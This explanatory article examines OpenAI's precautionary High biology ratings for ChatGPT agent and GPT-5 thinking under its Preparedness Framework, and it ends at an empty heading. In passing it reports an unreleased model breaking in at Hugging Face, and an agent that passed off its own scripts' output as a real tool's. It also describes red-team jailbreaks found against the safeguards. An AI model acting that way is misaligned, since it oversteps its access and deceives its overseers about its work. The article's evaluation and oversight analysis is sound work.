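# Treating an AI model as High capability when a lack of capability cannot be shown

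## What a High rating means and how OpenAI assigns one

A precautionary designation is an AI developer's decision to treat a model as having reached a dangerous level of capability without claiming to have shown that it has. OpenAI made this decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In the model's system card, the document that reports its safety tests, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. OpenAI has since done the same for other models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar decisions.

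OpenAI assigns these ratings under its Preparedness Framework, a published policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they require. OpenAI issued the first version on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The decisions of 2025 and 2026 were made under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025.

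Under the first version, OpenAI scored models low, medium, high or critical, and it could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* of February 2025 includes this rule. Version 2 drops the low and medium levels and rates capability separately from safeguards, so OpenAI can rate a model High and still release it if the safeguards are good enough.

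### The thresholds and the duties attached to them

The framework covers three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose them because each could lead to severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's announcement of version 2, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes High capability as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented ones.

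A model has High capability in biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the threshold does not cover the general public. The threats are known ones, so a model can be High without inventing anything. The threshold depends on novice uplift, which is how much better people with little training do at a task with a model than without it. OpenAI does not give a number for how much uplift counts as "meaningful".

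OpenAI measures a model's "counterfactual" help against what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into general use. If OpenAI instead compared each model only with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could greatly increase what novices can do without any single model counting as a meaningful help. The 2021 baseline is awkward to test directly, though, since a strict trial needs a comparison group that works without any later tools.

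A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a regulated or novel threat "without human intervention".

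| Level in biology | Who gains what | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Novices can create known threats | Meet its High standard for security; have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard before any release outside the company |
| Critical | Experts can develop novel threats, or the model can produce a threat unaided | Have safeguards during development too; halt further development until it has specified what would be sufficient |

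Security here means protecting the model from theft and tampering. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses such requests and resists attempts to trick it, that monitoring will catch misuse before it causes unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It can combine these arguments, which it sets out in a Safeguards Report.

Version 2 is still in force. OpenAI has announced a successor, but no third version had appeared by early December 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the plan as a rewrite and traced it to an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for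 sharing AI models, and to the possibility that another model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices for training.

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, applies version 2's definition of Critical to Astra, and OpenAI found that Astra meets it. The biology threshold has not changed either. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, contains the High definition almost word for word under the name "Tier 2". When OpenAI announced that document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious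 risks.

### From test scores to a finding

OpenAI's tests are meant to measure what a determined misuser could get out of a model, which may be much more than an ordinary user sees. Bringing out that full ability is called elicitation. Testers run the model at its strongest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI often trains a separate "helpful-only" model for this purpose that answers even unsafe requests.

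Section 3.3 of the framework describes how OpenAI uses those tests to reach a rating. OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. The biology tests cover sensitive information across five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold.

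The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group does not simply read off the scores. It makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. If it wants more, it can ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives: sessions in which experts try to draw dangerous help out of the model, assessments by outside organisations, or "wet lab" studies, in which people carry out physical laboratory work. OpenAI lists three possible outcomes of the group's review:

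- The model has crossed the threshold. The group recommends the corresponding safeguards.
- The model has not crossed it. The group may conclude this if the automated scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, and it may then recommend no further action.
- The group needs more evidence, and recommends deep dives.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

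The three outcomes do not include treating a model as High without finding that it is High. OpenAI does not forbid this, since it introduces the list with "These can include". But the framework sets no conditions for doing so, such as how much doubt is enough or what evidence would later justify removing the rating.

The need for a fourth outcome can arise when a model scores above an indicative threshold. The framework describes a route to a "not crossed" finding only for models that score below it. The group can order deeper studies, but a laboratory study with human participants takes time and may end without a clear answer. If the company wants to release the model in the meantime, section 3.3 provides no rating for it to use.

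The framework's section on safeguards contains one precautionary clause. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI will start work on the corresponding safeguards "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". This is close to a precautionary designation but weaker, because it obliges OpenAI to begin preparing but leaves open whether the safeguards must be running when a model of uncertain capability goes on sale. The clause may have more effect in practice than its wording requires, since a company that starts early is more likely to have working safeguards when a model's capability is uncertain.

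Better testing would reduce the number of doubtful cases, but two problems prevent it from eliminating them. The first is that elicitation is never finished. OpenAI regards any one round as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. According to the deep research card, more prompting, extra training, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out behaviour that the testers never saw. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not do the task under those conditions.

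The other problem is that the automated tests are proxies. They mostly measure whether a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work, whereas the High threshold concerns what a novice can make with the model's help. Someone with an excellent adviser may still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI's governance framework accepts that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not show it has. A proxy test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, while incomplete elicitation makes it look weaker than it is.

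### Releases on an inability claim

Until the spring of 2025 this uncertainty had little effect on releases, because OpenAI thought its models were clearly too weak. It wrote in the framework that "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, and that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology "even without safeguards in place". A claim that a model lacks a capability, backed by evidence, is called an inability claim. It is convenient for a developer because, if it holds, the capability is ruled out and nobody has to ask whether refusals and monitoring would stop a skilled attacker.

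In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, as medium risk in biology. Its tests had found that the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. But OpenAI also wrote that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" do so, which would cross the high-risk threshold. It expected this to happen "in the near future".

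The first models released under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeats the "on the cusp" passage. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High in any category, so OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, though it voluntarily added significant safeguards. OpenAI was still claiming that the models lacked High capability, but with a smaller margin. One of the biology tests was approaching saturation, the point at which a test can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

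On 18 June 2025, OpenAI went beyond its earlier warning and wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology, while o3 remained below that level. Executives told the news site Axios the same thing, and Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) emphasized amateurs who do not really understand what they are making.

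OpenAI conceded that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get to a biological weapon, and that they could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in wet lab studies of novices doing harmless substitute tasks, but would not wait for the results before putting safeguards in place. It also thought it unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. Early versions of the safeguards were already running on o3 and other models below the threshold: training to refuse harmful requests, automatic detection and blocking, human review, and account suspension.

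The forecast named no model and gave no date, so it was not a finding about any specific model. But if OpenAI later released a markedly stronger model as below High, it would have to explain why. A year later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the episode as a precedent, recalling the steps of June 2025 and writing that it was applying "the same principle" to Astra.

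### Three states of evidence

The evidence on whether a model meets a threshold can be in one of three states, but the framework provides a finding for only two.

| State of the evidence | What the developer can claim | Outcome under section 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be crossed | The model has the capability | Threshold crossed |
| Shown not to be crossed | The model lacks the capability (an inability claim) | Threshold not crossed |
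| Neither shown | Neither of these | More study, with no rating in the meantime |

Evidence that a model had crossed the biology threshold might come from a trial in which novices who used it succeeded at realistic laboratory tasks that similar people using 2021 tools could not do. Evidence that it had not might be scores well below the indicative thresholds after a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities. "Neither shown" means that the scores are too high to support a claim of inability, but there is no direct demonstration that novices gain enough from the model.

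At release, a model either has to meet the High safeguard standard or it does not, so a developer that cannot tell whether a model has High capability must postpone the release, release it as if it were below High, or release it with High safeguards. Wrongly treating a model as below High is by far the worse mistake, because novices may get real help towards a weapon with too little in their way. The opposite mistake mainly affects legitimate users, but the harm to them is not negligible. Under the approach OpenAI described in June 2025, the model gives the general public only high-level answers on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering, and withholds the step-by-step detail that a working biologist might need.

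OpenAI has since written in its governance framework that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It describes this past practice as an example of a safety margin but gives no test for when it would do so again.

OpenAI's choice of verb usually shows whether it is reporting a finding about a model's capability or deciding which safeguards apply. In the *GPT-5.6* system card, from July 2026, OpenAI reports a finding when it writes that "none of them reach" the High threshold in AI self-improvement. When it writes that it is "treating" the same three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, it settles which safeguards apply, but the wording doesn't show how strong the evidence was. For that, a reader has to look at the reasons OpenAI gives for each model.

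## ChatGPT agent, July 2025: the first precautionary High rating

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, four weeks after forecasting that upcoming models would reach High in biology. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, had told Axios to expect this of "some of the successors" of o3, and the agent is from the same model family. The agent combines deep research with Operator, an earlier tool that clicks and types in a web browser, and it can also run code.

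OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated the release as High in the biological and chemical category, on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not do the same in the other two tracked categories. The agent did about as well as o3 on the cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was below High. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI found no gain over earlier models. But the agent also did about as well as o3 on most of the biology tests, so the scores alone do not explain why OpenAI treated biology differently.

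### What the biology tests found

OpenAI ran four automated biology tests and compared the agent with earlier models and, in three of the tests, with people.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: fixing faulty laboratory procedures (108 questions) | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both | All scored lower than the agent |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Above 63%, not above 80% | Same |
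| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average 40% | Above | The agent did no better than they did |
| Questions on the five stages of making a weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage | o3 with web access also above 20% |

For ProtocolQA, OpenAI put serious errors into published procedures, described the failed result and asked how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory work provided the baselines. The agent beat every earlier model but did worse than the median scientist. This leaves it largely unclear whether the agent reached the High threshold, because that threshold concerns novices, and a model somewhat worse than a working scientist could still help a novice a great deal.

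Readers also cannot work out the ratings from this test. In April, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with web access scored 43%, above the median expert, but still rated o3 below High. By July, OpenAI had done more to exclude answers that the model could have picked up elsewhere, and o3 scored lower than the agent. OpenAI treated the agent as High even though its published score at release was below the median expert's.

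The tacit knowledge questions cover things that people normally learn only by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific never published the questions, so the models could not look up the answers. But all the models compared scored in the same range, so the test is of little use for telling them apart. In virology, even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average human score.

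The evidence of increased capability came mainly from outside testers. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried a helpful-only version. They found it roughly level with o3, but better at tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources. They thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

SecureBio's clearest quantitative result comes from World-Class Biology, a set of questions that only a few scientists could answer. SecureBio picked ten that o3 typically got wrong and that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is very small, and SecureBio chose the questions partly because o3 failed them, which would make almost any different model look better. The result suggests that the agent is better at research than o3, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate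 of how much better.

SecureBio's other results were mixed. On 25 questions from its Virology Capabilities Test, the agent got the same ones right as o3. On two other question sets it scored below o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and partly completed a simulated attempt to get around the controls on obtaining a pathogen. When it failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

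OpenAI also asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It came close to a subject expert on knowledge questions but was less reliable at carrying out tasks itself. The experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knows some biology, would still need practical skill and judgement. The model also made errors of detail that could set back even semi-experienced people by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts considered "the real threat" to be a resourceful novice who is willing to persist.

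These judgements are the evidence in the card most directly relevant to the High threshold, and they do not clearly place the agent above or below it. The framework's definition of a novice fits the undergraduate better than the graduate student with laboratory experience, so the people who gain the most may be slightly too skilled to count as novices. No novices took part, so the experts were also estimating how much the model would help other people.

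### A trial with novices

OpenAI ran a controlled trial of novice uplift to test its safeguards. A contractor recruited people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, with 10 to 15 long-answer questions on producing either anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They had search engines but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other.

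| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (average with the agent − average without it) / standard deviation

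OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of d = 0.6, which it called large, and tested whether the observed effect exceeded that figure. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, so OpenAI concluded that the agent had no large effect on people's ability to answer.

The reverse test, of whether the effect is smaller than d = 0.6, would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01. That is fair evidence that the effect is below 0.6, whereas a high p-value usually means only that a test failed to find something. The trial is much less informative about smaller effects. The published averages and intervals imply a d of about 0.25 for abrin and about zero for anthrax. The abrin results fit about equally well with no effect and with an effect of 0.5, which statisticians conventionally call medium.

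It matters more for the High rating that the novices used a pre-release version of the product with safeguards running. The comparison condition, search engines without a chatbot, was close to the framework's 2021 baseline. But the trial measured how much help novices could get with safeguards running, while the High threshold concerns how much the model could help them without any. OpenAI reported no matching trial of the helpful-only version. Even that would have left out laboratory work, which a written quiz cannot test.

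### The argument from small increases

OpenAI explained the decision in a short passage at the start of the card's biology section. It had seen an "incremental improvement" over earlier models that were already on the cusp of High. Each recent increase might look minor in isolation, but OpenAI believed that "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold". With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

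1. OpenAI's earlier models were on the cusp of High capability in biology.
2. ChatGPT agent is somewhat more capable in biology than those models.
3. Increases that look minor one at a time can together carry a model across the threshold.
4. So ChatGPT agent may have crossed the threshold, although no test shows that it has.
5. Putting weak safeguards on a High model is a much worse mistake than putting strong safeguards on a model that does not need them.
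6. So OpenAI should treat ChatGPT agent as High.

The card contains premises 1 to 3 and leaves premise 5 implicit, but OpenAI had written in June that it wanted to be proactive "given the stakes". *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a stronger version from Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

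The argument is weakest in the step from premise 3 to the claim that this particular model may have crossed the High threshold. If each release adds to capability, and the additions do not shrink towards zero, some model will eventually be the first to pass any fixed threshold. But this does not show which model that will be. The same reasoning applied equally well to o3, which OpenAI rated below High.

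To judge whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI needs to know how far the previous model was from it and how large the latest increase in capability was. OpenAI describes the distance as "on the cusp" but gives no measurement to support this estimate. The automated tests show little or no increase, but SecureBio found a real but narrow improvement in literature research. If the distance was small, this is enough evidence to say that the agent *may* have crossed the threshold. It is not enough to say that the agent probably did, and OpenAI did not claim this.

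In OpenAI's defence, comparing each model only with the last one would be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools and that each new model adds two percentage points. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase. A company is unlikely to run a trial that size before every release, so each model would look no more dangerous than its predecessor. After ten releases a quarter of novices would succeed, and the company would never have had a reason to rate a model High.

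In the same example, a trial comparing the tenth model with 2021 tools would need only about 50 people in each group to detect the rise from 5% to 25%. Measuring from a fixed baseline solves the problem of small increases, and OpenAI's framework already calls for such a baseline. The cumulative argument is a good reason to apply safeguards while that measurement is missing, but not a substitute for it.

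OpenAI does not say how much help counts as "meaningful", so even with perfect measurements, two careful people could disagree about which release was the first to reach High. In that case, OpenAI has to choose where the stricter safeguards begin, and premise 5 is a reason to start them early.

### "No definitive evidence" and "cannot rule out"

OpenAI wrote in both the card and its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This wording means that the evidence does not prove the model crossed the threshold, whereas "We cannot rule it out" would mean that the evidence does not prove the model stayed below it.

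A lack of definitive evidence for a capability does not imply an inability to rule it out, nor the reverse. For example, OpenAI has no definitive evidence that a pocket calculator can help someone make a weapon, but it can rule that out. So a lack of definitive evidence is not by itself a reason to add safeguards. Being unable to rule the capability out is a reason, because the developer then cannot rely on a claim that the model lacks it. A precautionary designation makes sense when both conditions hold, but OpenAI stated only that it lacked definitive evidence.

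Neither the card nor the launch announcement uses the phrase "cannot rule out." Barak didn't use it either. He said "we can't say for sure" that the model can enable a novice, which means that proof is missing. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, repeated the wording about definitive evidence. In 2026, OpenAI explicitly said that it could not rule out High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

Readers can still infer that OpenAI could not rule out High capability in July 2025. It had placed its earlier models on the cusp of High and thought that steps like this one could take a model over the threshold, and Barak called the risk "very real". OpenAI would be unlikely to say this if it were confident that the agent was below High. But readers cannot tell how strong the case was, because OpenAI did not identify the indicative thresholds for these biology tests or report whether the agent exceeded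 them. A score above one of them would have explained why OpenAI could not simply find the High threshold "not crossed".

Gu also defined High in a way that would make the distinction unnecessary. In posts quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Gu wrote that a model is High if it "could significantly lower barriers to bio misuse—even if risk isn't certain". By that definition, the agent was High and the rating was an ordinary one. But the framework's definition requires that the model can give the help, and it has no clause about uncertainty.

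News reports made the distinction even less clear. Nolan reported the caveats from Barak and Gu, but also wrote that the classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, a claim OpenAI had declined to make. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) explained the classification by saying that the model "could potentially" help a novice, which is closer to "cannot rule out" than OpenAI's own sentence.

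OpenAI has not since said that it found the agent to have High capability. It described the agent as "the first model we treated as High Capability in biology" in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, its May 2026 announcement of a programme giving biodefence developers access to its life sciences model.

### The safeguards OpenAI activated

OpenAI planned its safeguards around an attacker who would need to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It considered both a novice acquiring or making a known threat, which the High threshold covers, and an expert creating or modifying one. The threshold does not cover the second case, but outside advisers thought it worrying enough to guard against.

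The main layers were these:

- **Training.** The model refuses all requests for help with weapons. On dual-use biology, meaning work with both legitimate and harmful applications, it withholds detailed instructions.
- **Monitoring.** A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology, including the results that its tools return. It passes anything relevant to a reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer.
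- **Enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for attempts at misuse. OpenAI bans the accounts responsible and may report extreme cases to the police.
- **Repair.** A team fixes newly discovered jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would get answers to all ten of its test questions.

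OpenAI tested the layers separately. With training alone, the agent safely answered 88% of difficult prompts written by testers with relevant PhDs, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, but about 35% of what it flagged there was content it should have let through. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses, which is a drawback if the agent was below High. To reduce such blocking for biologists, it was building a trusted access programme that would give vetted institutions detailed answers on dual-use work.

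Outside testers found weaknesses in the safeguards before the release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks, meaning jailbreaks that work across many different requests, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of testing. It warned that relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use was a potential single point of failure, but it also found the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

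### Reactions to the decision

Barak's public case for the rating went beyond the card. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle in biology than with nuclear weapons, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought an agent without safeguards "could narrow that knowledge gap" by giving advice closer to an expert's. This is a good reason to worry about a better adviser, although the seven experts had found that laboratory skill would still hold novices back. Gu stressed that safeguards under the framework had become "an operational requirement" both for the agent and for more capable models after it.

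Mowshowitz approved of the logic and wrote that safeguards should be in place "when you might need them, not when you prove you definitely need them". A commenter on his post wondered whether the safeguards would stop anyone moderately determined.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, also praised the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran recommended the High classification "even without definitive evidence of risk" as a model for other developers. But Teran thought the real test would be how the protections performed in use, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect an attacker.

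Two months later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) described more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the UK institute on the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Towards the end of the most intensive testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was finished. The testers also had advantages that real attackers lack, such as access to the monitor's reasoning and an exemption from bans. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

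The most detailed criticism came from AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices. Its *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025) accepts that the agent might have High capability but objects that the same was true of o3. o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on virology questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave novices no meaningful help. An earlier post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, had similarly objected that OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp" without saying how it reached that conclusion or what results would change its mind.

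The cumulative argument does not answer this objection, because it can explain why two similar models might fall on different sides of a threshold but not why OpenAI put the threshold between these two. OpenAI can point out that o3 already had early versions of the safeguards, so the difference in ratings matters less in practice. If the two models are as similar as AI Lab Watch believes, the natural conclusion is that OpenAI should have treated o3 as High too, not that it was wrong to rate the agent High.

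AI Lab Watch also noted that OpenAI's safeguards were now "load-bearing", since the company was for the first time arguing that a model was safe because of its safeguards and not because it lacked dangerous capabilities. That made weaknesses in the safeguards more serious. AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would work, since a banned user could open another account, and thought the weakest assumption was that users could not keep jailbreaking the system. It still judged OpenAI's work similar in quality to Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's and better than every other company's.

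AI Lab Watch also complained about security. A High rating also requires OpenAI to bring its security up to its High standard. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had activated the "associated safeguards" and briefly described its security measures, but did not state outright that they met the standard. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI probably believed they did, and added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly have checked the claim.

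## GPT-5 thinking and its successors: readiness as the reason

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 is a system of several models. A fast one answers most questions, a slower one called GPT-5 thinking reasons before it answers, and a router chooses between them. GPT-5 thinking is the successor to o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April.

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the agent card's caveat about "definitive evidence" almost word for word and describes the High rating as "a precautionary approach".

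The biology section gives a different reason from the one OpenAI gave in July, which was that a series of small increases might already have carried the agent across the threshold. In August, OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might be capable enough to cross the threshold.

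### A reason about future models

Safeguards for High capability take time to set up and probably improve with use. If OpenAI waited for a test to show that an update had crossed the threshold, it would have to delay the update while it built the safeguards, or rely on safeguards it had never run at that scale. Treating the current model as High avoids both problems.

A simple comparison separates this reason from the one OpenAI gave in July. Let *q* be the chance that the current model is High, and *H* the expected harm from releasing a High model with weaker safeguards. Let *p* be the chance that an update will soon be High, and *U* the cost of being unprepared for it. If running the safeguards now costs *c*, they are worth running when

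qH + pU > c

The July argument depends on *qH*, while the readiness argument depends on *pU*. The inequality can hold even if *q* is zero, so OpenAI could be certain that GPT-5 thinking was below High and still have a good reason to apply the safeguards, which is to prepare for future models.

OpenAI did not quantify any of these, and the word "primarily" leaves some doubt about the present model. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5 thinking pro, a setting that uses more parallel computation on each question, reflects that doubt. OpenAI gave this setting the same rating and ran the biology tests on it separately, because GPT-5 thinking was "near the High threshold" and the extra computation can raise scores.

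Tests could show that GPT-5 thinking was below High, but they could do little to weaken the readiness argument. If a laboratory trial had found that novices gained nothing from the model, *q* would have fallen to almost zero, but *p* would have fallen only as far as the trial changed OpenAI's expectations about its next models. Evaluating the readiness argument would require forecasts of how fast the models were improving and how long new safeguards take to build, and OpenAI's biology assessment contains neither. The argument also applies indefinitely, because a company that keeps updating its models always has another one to prepare for.

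A model on the cusp of a threshold has not literally reached it, so OpenAI could instead have found the threshold "not crossed" and added safeguards voluntarily, as it did with o3. But a company can weaken voluntary safeguards whenever they become inconvenient. Under a High designation, OpenAI has to meet its High standard, and the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. This is an advantage of designating the model High, though doing so makes the label less informative about what the model can do.

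### The comparison with o3

OpenAI could not easily have reused its July argument, which depended on some increase in capability over the previous model. SecureBio had found an improvement in literature research with ChatGPT agent, but it found GPT-5 thinking "broadly similar in capability" to o3 after running each model ten times on four sets of biology questions.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 thinking | o3 | Human experts |
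|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% ± 1.7 | 42.0% ± 0.9 | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% ± 3.2 | 58.3% ± 2.1 | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% ± 1.3 | 49.2% ± 2.1 | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 44.1% ± 3.3 | None given |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the ten runs. The differences in virology and molecular biology are small enough to be due to chance. o3's lead on human pathogens is nearly four times its standard error, and GPT-5 thinking's lead on World-Class Biology is about two and a half times, so these differences are probably real. Averaged over the four tests, GPT-5 thinking scored 47.7% and o3 scored 48.4%.

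Both models scored far above the human experts, who answered questions chosen to suit their specialities. This is a reason to worry about both models, but it does not distinguish one from the other. xAI's Grok 4 scored about as well as both models on most of the tests.

SecureBio also compared helpful-only versions. GPT-5 thinking did better on molecular biology (48.2% against 41.1%) and slightly worse on human pathogens (42.9% against 46.0%). On the human pathogen questions, both helpful-only versions scored more than ten points below the ordinary versions. The training that removes refusals may also remove some ability. If so, a helpful-only test can understate what someone could get by jailbreaking the ordinary model.

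The results on longer tasks were just as mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the helpful-only GPT-5 thinking scored 0.825 for designing plasmids (small loops of DNA), against 0.830 for o3. It did better than o3 at getting around the screening of DNA orders (0.579 against 0.493) and worse at programming a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22). With its safeguards in place, GPT-5 thinking refused all the longer tasks.

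OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. o3 remained the best model on the tacit knowledge questions. ChatGPT agent with web access remained the best at fixing published laboratory procedures, where every model still did worse than the median expert. On a harder version of the virology test, all the models scored above the median expert's 22.1%.

GPT-5 thinking came first on TroubleshootingBench, a new test that OpenAI built from procedures unavailable online. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 procedures they had used themselves, then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model had to find and correct each mistake. Twelve other scientists took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%.

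GPT-5 thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3 on TroubleshootingBench. The benchmark has 156 questions, so this is a difference of one or two questions, which is far too small to show that one model is more dangerous than the other.

### Why equal scores got different ratings

OpenAI found in April that o3 was below High, but in August it treated GPT-5 thinking, which had about the same biology scores, as High. If the April finding was correct and the models were equally capable, GPT-5 thinking was also below High. If OpenAI was unsure about GPT-5 thinking, it should have been equally unsure about o3. If the August decision was a precaution against what GPT-5 thinking could already do, it is hard to reconcile with the April finding.

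Readiness avoids this problem and is the best defence of the different ratings. OpenAI was replacing o3 and planned to update GPT-5 thinking, so it made sense to build the safeguards around GPT-5 thinking even though it was no more dangerous than o3. Applying High safeguards had also become easier. OpenAI had no complete set in April, but by August it was already running one for ChatGPT agent and could extend it.

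This defence explains why OpenAI gave GPT-5 thinking stronger protection, but not why it left o3 with a lower rating. o3 was still in use when the card came out, so someone who wanted dangerous help could have chosen it instead. o3's early safeguards made this less serious. But if OpenAI had lost confidence in its April finding, it should have revised o3's rating as well.

The two ratings are consistent as a record of which safeguards OpenAI has decided to apply, but not as a ranking of how dangerous the models are, so nobody can use them to measure progress between April and August. Improvement alone also does not earn a model a High rating. In the same card, an outside tester found GPT-5 thinking better than o3 at attacking computer systems, but OpenAI still rated it below High in cybersecurity.

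### How the wording changed

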